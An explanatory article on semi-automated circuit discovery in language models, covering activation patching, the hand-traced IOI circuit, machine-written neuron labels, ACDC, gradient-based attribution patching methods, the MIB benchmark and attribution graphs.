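# Semi-automated circuit discovery: how automated and manual interpretability have converged

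## Circuits by hand and descriptions by machine: the two starting points

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers measure the values inside the network, change some of them and observe the effect on the output. For a long time, they studied language models in one of two ways. Some traced a single small behaviour by hand until they could name the parts of the network responsible. Others used a second language model to write a short description of each of the network's hundreds of thousands of neurons, but didn't study how the neurons work together. Semi-automated circuit discovery lies between these approaches, with software doing some of the steps of tracing a behaviour and people doing the rest.

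### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Components in each layer add to this list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after any layer as the sum of the initial token representation and everything that the components up to that layer have added. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what a single component contributed.

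The components are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. At the end of "John gave a drink to", for example, a head can copy information about the name "Mary" from an earlier position to the current one. The head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it copies. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each a single number that rises when its input fits some pattern, such as a four-digit year. Finally, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. If "Mary" has the highest logit, it is the most likely next word.

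A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for one behaviour, for example the heads that together produce "Mary". A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to a recognisable pattern, such as mentions of the colour blue. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train auxiliary networks to separate the features. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations h, re-expresses it as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds h from z. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the rebuilding step. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises having too much of z switched on. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives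 the example of features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" that combine into one for talk about basketball.

### Activation patching

To find out which components matter, researchers copy internal values from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal values. She then runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's value, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. If the logit of "Paris" goes up and that of "Rome" goes down, the component carried information about which landmark the prompt names. She repeats this for every component of interest.

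Patching only finds components that respond to differences between the two prompts. Both sentences are in English and the answer to both is a place, so it misses the components that handle language or grammar. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would find the components that handle language, but not those that handle landmarks.

The direction of the swap also matters. Researchers call the prompt that shows the behaviour clean and the other one corrupted. Copying clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs it. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, takes an unchanged output after a denoising patch to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, but the patched component may still belong to the circuit.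 Suppose component C gives the right answer only when A and B both carry the right value. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but noising A breaks the behaviour, which shows that A belongs to the circuit. If either A or B is enough, noising A does nothing because B still works, and only denoising shows that A plays a part. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real transformers contain both arrangements.

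Ablation is a cruder relative of patching, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average value. Path patching is more targeted and changes only what one component passes to one chosen recipient.

### A circuit found by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching and used it to trace what became the standard example of a circuit found by hand. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

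The researchers built their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Their metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This metric somewhat overstates the model's ability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI in GPT-2 small as a test bed, counts a success only when the model's next token is the expected name, and by that measure the model succeeds 79.7% of the time.

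The team then worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, inserted the head's value from the second run into the direct path from that head to the logits, and held all other heads fixed. Patching most heads had little effect, but patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the logit difference. Those three mostly attended to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this on the weights, they fed name tokens through the part of each head that determines what it writes and checked whether the same name came out among the top five logits. It did in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. They named the three "name mover heads", then looked for the earlier heads that determine where the name movers attend, and for the heads that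 feed those. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write the opposite, which lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
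| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to detect the repetition by a second route |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are out of action |

Some of the most careful work was on the S-inhibition heads, which could be transmitting which name occurred twice or where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues made six sets of sentences, one for each combination of identity (original, random or inverted) and position (original or inverted), and patched in the heads' outputs from each set. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, where an original signal counts as 1, an inverted one as −1 and a random one as 0. The heads therefore send both signals, and position affects the logit difference more than twice as much as identity.

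The researchers found the backup heads by accident. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They kept the eight with the largest effect, using a 2% threshold they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers.

The team tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that have no repeated name, and the remainder reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well. Every MLP layer also stayed in place throughout, and the study leaves their role mostly unexplained. To test completeness, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from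 the whole model, and checked that the two still behaved alike. The two matched for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets that opened a gap of as much as 3.09, nearly the entire effect. These sets mixed heads of several classes in ways that the researchers could not interpret. To test minimality, they checked whether each head was needed, and every one shifted the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

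Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction: if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, an extra sentence about Mary should make errors more likely. With that sentence added, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra sentence about John made no such difference. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

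### Descriptions written by a model

All that work explained one behaviour in one small model. The larger GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, too many for people to examine one by one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain them instead.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4, as the explainer, received these texts with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron fires on. GPT-4 was then used as the simulator. Given only the phrase and some text, it predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The phrase's score is the correlation between the predicted and true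 activations.

In an invented example, the text is "We meet on Tuesday morning", and the neuron's true activations on the five words are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. From the label "days of the week", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. Both lists have a mean of 2. Subtracting it gives −2, −2, −2, 6, 0 for the true activations and −2, −2, −2, 8, −2 for the predictions. Multiplying these pairwise and adding the products gives 60. Dividing by the square root of 48 × 80, the two sums of squares, gives a score of 0.97. If the label had been "times of day", the simulator might have predicted 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The products would then add up to zero, giving a score of zero.

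Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding measure, in which they put the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL and checked how much its outputs changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

The results date from 2023 and were obtained with GPT-4. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the post that announced the paper of the same title, reports that over 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and humans wrote better ones. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, even on a test set that included the texts that activated them most. The research group EleutherAI later estimated that automatically describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods, and found the machine's explanations similar to human ones.

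However, a high score did not mean that a label was accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored 0.8 or more, using purpose-built sentences. Of the strings that fitted a label, 64% activated the neuron (precision), and of the strings that activated the neuron, 50% fitted the label (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not for Thursday. Within this high-scoring group, a label's original score had almost no relation to how well it did on the new tests.

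Huang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the text sampled for the score, which consisted of five passages that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001", half of the label is wrong. The label can still get a perfect score, because five random passages will hardly ever contain "2001". Human evaluations can also miss such errors. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most of them use only the inputs that activate a neuron most, so they measure recall and ignore precision.

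When Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values between prompts, as in activation patching, they found little or no evidence that the neurons played a causal role in the concepts their labels named. Better sampling alone would not fix this, because a label describes when a neuron fires but not what the firing is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be preparing a capital letter for the next word, or it might be counting sentences. Wang and colleagues had already run into the same problem while studying the IOI circuit. Induction heads were known for continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to where "John" first occurred, which no description of the heads in isolation would have revealed.

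### The stages of a circuit study

The two projects did rather different work, which is easier to see if one splits a circuit study into stages. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the workflow up to the point where a circuit has been found, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) orders the whole enterprise as decomposition, description and validation. Combined, and with grouping as a step of its own, they give five stages:

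1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset that brings it out and a metric, and decide what counts as a unit (for IOI: name completion, 15 templates, logit difference, attention heads).
2. Localise: find the units and connections that the behaviour depends on (the 26 heads).
3. Group the units that play the same role (the seven classes).
4. Explain in words what each group does and how the groups work together (find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other).
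5. Validate the account by intervention or prediction (the three tests and the extra sentence about Mary).

In practice, researchers often repeat these stages, returning to an earlier one when a test fails. They added the backup heads to the circuit after a failed test.

Wang and colleagues did all five stages by hand. Bills and colleagues had no behaviour to explain and did no localising or grouping. They automated the fourth stage, one neuron at a time, and a less demanding version of the fifth. The two groups had optimised different parts of the job, and it is not obvious that they were ever competing. They would compete if machine descriptions of single parts could replace a traced circuit, or if people could trace circuits by hand across a whole model, but neither was close to possible in 2023. The methods could instead fit together, with software taking over one stage after another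 and people judging the results.

Some of the researchers involved evidently saw no conflict between the two approaches. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the IOI paper and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which automatically groups and labels the parts of a circuit and scores the labels with an explainer and a simulator adapted from Bills and colleagues. Localisation was automated first, however. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the patching experiments and left the explaining to the researcher.

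## Search algorithms tested on circuits people had already found

Most of the work in tracing a circuit goes into patching experiments. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components, and a researcher working by hand can only test the ones she suspects matter. Conmy and colleagues wrote a program that tests them all. They could compare its results with the handful of circuits people had already traced.

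### How ACDC prunes a graph

Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each component to every later component that receives its output. The researcher supplies clean and corrupted prompts. For IOI, the corrupted prompts contain three different names, so there is no repeated name to detect.

To delete an edge, ACDC replaces the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the next-token probabilities of the pruned graph with those of the full model. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The search goes as follows:

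1. Start with the full graph and a threshold τ.
2. Go to the output node and list the edges that enter it, from later layers to earlier ones.
3. Replace the value on one of these edges with its corrupted value and run the model.
4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. When all the edges into a node have had their turn, move one node back and repeat, until the search reaches the input.

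If G is the full model and H is the graph as pruned so far, ACDC deletes an edge when D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ.

In an example with invented numbers, heads A, B and D write to the output, and head C feeds B. A and B do the same job, so either one is enough. The threshold is 0.10.

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence after | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D → output | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Delete |
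| A → output | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Delete |
| B → output | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Keep |
| C → B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Keep |

The search returns the circuit C → B → output, with a divergence of 0.08. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, so many small losses can add up. Head A looked unimportant only because B was still working when the search tested A. If the search had tested B first, it would have deleted B and kept A. Real models contain similar duplicates, including the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Conmy and colleagues found one task on which the order of testing changed their results.

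### Recovery of the human circuits

The headline result comes from a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had traced the circuit by hand and found early components that respond to the "17" and late MLP layers that raise the logits of larger numbers. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But they were only about a quarter of that circuit's 262 edges, as Conmy and colleagues implemented it.

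On IOI, an ACDC run with a threshold of 0.0575 returned nine heads. All nine belong to the 26-head human circuit, and together they are enough to complete the task, but the other 17 heads are missing, including the negative name movers. (The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the nine include the previous token heads.) When the researchers had ACDC optimise the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because removing heads that harm performance does not reduce the logit difference. With KL divergence and a much lower threshold, ACDC found negative heads, but the graph grew to 443 edges and included several heads outside the human circuit.

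Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds so that they could compare settings without picking a single threshold. At each one, they recorded the share of the human circuit's edges that ACDC kept and the share of other edges that it wrongly kept. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted values | Task's own metric, corrupted values | KL divergence, zeros |
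|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The 68-edge Greater-Than circuit came from a run that used the task's own metric. Across thresholds, that setting had an AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing, even though one threshold gave an excellent circuit. A researcher with no human circuit to compare against would have found it hard to tell which threshold that was.

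Replacing edge values with zeros rather than corrupted values made recovery worse on all three tasks but better on two toy models. A compiler called tracr had generated each toy model's weights from a program, so the true circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros, but with corrupted values its AUC was 0.68 on one and 0.20 on the other.

### Errors in the human circuits

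When an algorithm's circuit differs from the one people found, the error is sometimes in the human circuit. In the docstring task, a four-layer attention-only model fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The researchers who first traced its circuit listed eight heads. ACDC left out two of them, which turned out to be irrelevant on the prompts used. It also included a head that the researchers had added later because it improved performance, and showed for the first time where that head fits in the circuit. ACDC missed one supporting head, which it found only when it kept a larger graph.

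The edges of the human circuits are also partly a matter of convention. To get a list of edges for IOI, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the next and added the connections to the MLP layers, which gave 1,041 edges. Nobody had tested each of these separately. The human circuits don't fully reproduce the model's behavior either. The Greater-Than circuit puts 72 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, compared with 84 for the full GPT-2 small model. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the human circuits they treat as "ground truth" probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

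### Estimating patching from gradients

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge. The nine-head IOI run took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, but runs that kept over a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The model in these runs is one of the smallest that anyone studies. Larger models have more edges to test, and each test takes more compute.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If L is the metric and e is the value on an edge, then

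effect of corrupting e ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the gradient ∂L/∂e taken on the clean prompt. The gradient is the slope of the metric, or how much L changes for a small change in e. If corruption lowers an activation from 5 to 3 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. Edges carry lists of numbers, so in practice one multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

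Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces tens of thousands of runs with three passes. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted values, and one backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, gives the slope for every edge at once. EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the top k.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks (IOI, docstring and Greater-Than). EAP had a higher AUC on two of them, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. This is surprising because EAP's estimates of edge effects are poor. In the docstring model, they explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were on average about twice the real size. But to recover a circuit, a method only has to rank the important edges above the rest. On IOI, only six edges outside the human circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed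 and colleagues also ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had shortlisted. This worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task, and they recommended running EAP first and then ACDC.

### Repairs to the gradient

EAP can miss important edges because it relies on the gradient at a single point. If a head's output has already moved the metric as far as it can, a small change in that output makes no difference. The gradient is then zero and EAP scores the edge as unimportant, even though removing the output entirely would badly hurt performance. With KL divergence, every edge has a zero gradient, because the clean model's divergence from itself is at its minimum. EAP therefore can't use the metric that had worked best for ACDC on IOI and Greater-Than.

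Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which input words matter. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient for each blend and averages:

effect ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, summed over m blends.

In an invented example, the clean value is 5, the corrupted value is 0, and L is a loss, so a rise means worse performance. From the mostly corrupted blend to the clean prompt, the slopes are −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0. EAP uses only the slope at the clean prompt, which is 0, so it gives the edge a score of 0. EAP-IG averages the slopes to −0.2 and multiplies by −5, predicting that the loss will rise by 1.0. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough, so the method needs far less computation than real patching.

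Relevance patching, or RelP, deals with noisy gradients differently. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) kept the activation difference but replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the components. The backward pass treats certain parts of the network as constants, such as the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation step.

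GPT-2's neurons, for example, apply the function x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This function has a slope of zero near x = −0.75, so an ordinary gradient gives the neuron's input no credit there. RelP holds Φ(x) fixed and uses its value at that point, about 0.23, in place of the slope. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They also built circuits of sparse features for subject-verb agreement in a small model. The circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, and finding them took less computation. The IOI experiment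 shows that RelP estimates patching much better than attribution patching does, but not that patching one component at a time finds the right circuit.

### Overlap and faithfulness

Most earlier tests measured overlap, the share of parts that two circuits have in common. Hanna and colleagues argue that overlap is the wrong measure because people study a circuit in place of the full model, so the circuit should behave like the full model. To measure this, Hanna and colleagues corrupted every edge outside the circuit, measured performance, and rescaled it so that 1 matches the full model on clean prompts and 0 matches it on corrupted ones.

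EAP's circuits overlap well with the ones people found, but this test exposed serious failures. One of the six tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuit for this task was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and little else works without that edge. EAP also selected many heads without any of the edges leading into them, which made those heads useless. After the researchers removed them, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty.

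EAP-IG matched or outperformed EAP on all six tasks. On naming a country from its capital, it was ahead by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at around 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

Hanna and colleagues then ran circuits on each other's tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and near-identical ones succeed. Overlap is a less reliable guide in the middle of the range. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for naming a country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both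 numbers. The category circuit is much larger, which partly explains the difference.

In one test, ACDC closely reproduced a human circuit that doesn't do the docstring task. At one threshold, it returned a circuit of 34 edges, very similar to the 37-edge human one, which counts as a success when measured by overlap. The full model's average logit difference is 0.48 in favour of the right variable name, but the figure is −1.7 for ACDC's circuit and −1.6 for the human circuit, so on average both give a wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A larger ACDC circuit of 258 edges reached 0.58.

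A circuit can score well on faithfulness because it lacks the components that hold performance back, as in the small IOI circuit without negative heads. Hanna and colleagues suspect something similar in their category task, where EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit and real patching did not. Many different circuits can also reach the same score. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the model, addresses this problem, but it takes a lot of computation, and Hanna and colleagues did not run it on their circuits.

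### Scores on a common benchmark

Different studies used different tasks and metrics, which made the methods hard to rank. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a shared benchmark with four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters. For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute the faithfulness f of each. Their main score for how closely circuits match the model is

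CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where k is the share of edges in the circuit. Zero is best. A companion score, CPR, is the area under f itself and rewards circuits that perform well.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check recovered circuits against the true one instead of one a person had found. The table shows some of the results, with "Science" referring to the harder set of science questions.

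| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Science, Llama-3.1 (CMD) | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG has the best average over the benchmark, though plain EAP does better in some cells. Surprisingly, real patching, which EAP and EAP-IG only estimate, does badly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Real patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. The second explanation, if correct, also weakens the case for RelP, since the main evidence for RelP is its close agreement with real patching.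 The published comparison includes neither RelP nor ACDC.

CMD also gives little weight to circuits small enough for people to read. The integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges make up only a tenth of the score. A tenth of GPT-2 small's edges is over 3,000.

Later entries improved on these baselines. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions helped. In 2026, a company lab released CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 discovery algorithms. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, its developers, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), recommend EAP-IG as the default. They still list RelP as a research-stage method, meaning they have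 validated it only on IOI in GPT-2. Both choices reflect their judgement about which methods are dependable, not a new ranking.

### The heads that attribution patching dropped

A circuit can have a good average score and still lack a part that matters for the explanation. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) ran EAP on IOI and kept only about 6% of the edges. The resulting circuit was missing some of the S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. These heads affect the output only through other heads and work as a group, so each one's score is low.

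The hybrid method, HAP, uses EAP only for a lenient first round of pruning. It then applies edge pruning, which gives each remaining edge a value between 0 and 1 and trains these values together to keep the output close to the full model's while switching most edges off. Because the edges are adjusted jointly, this step can detect heads that matter in combination. HAP kept four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where the first number is the layer), the same number as in the human circuit.

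At the same circuit size, EAP took 4 seconds and agreed with the human circuit at a rate of 0.698. Edge pruning alone took 2,921 seconds and reached 0.772, and HAP took 1,579 seconds and reached 0.759. The logit differences were 3.13 for EAP, 3.48 for edge pruning and 3.42 for HAP. EAP's circuit was missing some of the heads in a class on which the human explanation depends, but its logit difference was only 8% lower than HAP's, so someone who checked only the logit difference might well have accepted the circuit. Gu and colleagues could see what was missing because people had already named those heads. They tested only this task in one model, so how often the same thing happens on tasks that nobody has traced by hand is unknown.

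### What people still supplied

Before running any of these algorithms, a person has to notice a behaviour and choose to study it, find a model that shows it reliably, and write or collect prompts that bring it out.

Most methods also require the researcher to pair each prompt with a corrupted one, and the difference between the two determines what the search can find. Seth and colleagues say that constructing these pairs is the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery mostly confined to a few standard tasks. Their library builds pairs from user-specified templates, and two of its methods need no corrupted prompts.

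The researcher also decides what counts as a unit. In the docstring circuit, people had found a head that does two jobs at two positions in the text. To save computing time, Conmy and colleagues did not split their graph by position, so no setting of ACDC could have revealed that the head does both jobs. The researcher chooses the metric and the threshold (or the number of edges to keep) too, and the AUC table above shows how much these choices can matter.

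Chris Mathwin and colleagues made early use of ACDC on a circuit nobody had traced before, the one GPT-2 small uses to choose a pronoun after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". Conmy and colleagues recount that ACDC returned a graph whose busiest node was an MLP layer at the word "is", which would have been hard to guess from the sentence. The researchers interpreted the graph themselves, as a route in three steps: early components process the name, middle heads carry the information to "is", and late heads collect it from there to produce "he". They then looked at the model's attention on ordinary, unpatched runs and found that the middle heads do attend to the name and the late heads to "is".

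## Attribution graphs: built by machine, read by people

The busiest node in the pronoun circuit that ACDC returned was a whole MLP layer. That shows roughly where the computation happens, but an MLP layer does many unrelated things, and the graph doesn't show which of them matters. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method that first splits the MLP layers into features and then draws the connections between the features. The result, called an attribution graph, covers one prompt and one output token. The software needs no corrupted prompt, so the researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand which difference to look for, but she still has to work out what the graph means.

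### Replacing the MLP layers

The method needs a transcoder, which the researchers train once for each model. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder: each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

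where W(k→ℓ) holds what the features of layer k write at layer ℓ. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards both accuracy and having few features active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a seven-step path in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The cross-layer version merged these Copenhagen features into features of the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less faithful to the model. The longer graph also included Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one omitted.

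Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. That is too inaccurate to explain a particular output, so the researchers correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true one. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each position attends to each earlier one) and the normalisation scaling factors at the values observed in the original model. The corrected version reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, though it may compute that output differently.

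Both corrections leave gaps in the explanation. An error term influences other parts of the graph, but nothing in the graph explains the error term. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and they could not trace where the refusal came from.

Freezing attention hides why information moved. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show that a head attended to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". The method would probably also do badly on IOI, because the S-inhibition heads act by changing attention. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases. Tools for tracing attention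 came later. In a 2026 newsletter, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, announced support for graphs that include attention, based on work by the OpenMOSS group.

### The weight of an edge

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the most likely outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

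Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is how much the input to t rises for each unit of that activation. To get w, the software follows what s writes along every frozen path to t, either straight up the residual stream or across positions through attention heads, and measures how well it matches the direction that t reads:

w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from s up to the one before t,

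where d_s(ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, J(ℓ→t) combines the frozen paths, and e_t is the direction that t reads. Paths through other features don't count towards this edge, because those features have edges of their own.

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them is 2.0. A "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.3. These sum to an input of 2.9, and "say Austin" switches on if that exceeds its threshold.

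The contributions add up exactly because the researchers freeze everything nonlinear between one feature and the next. The graphs therefore avoid the changing slopes that cause errors in attribution patching. But their edges describe the replacement model, and the original model may work differently.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, the software takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is now the table of rescaled edges, the influences are

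B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. In the example above, the "Texas" feature supplies 2.0 of a total of 3.5 in absolute terms, or 0.57. If "say Austin" in turn supplies half the input to the output "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.57 × 0.5, about 0.29.

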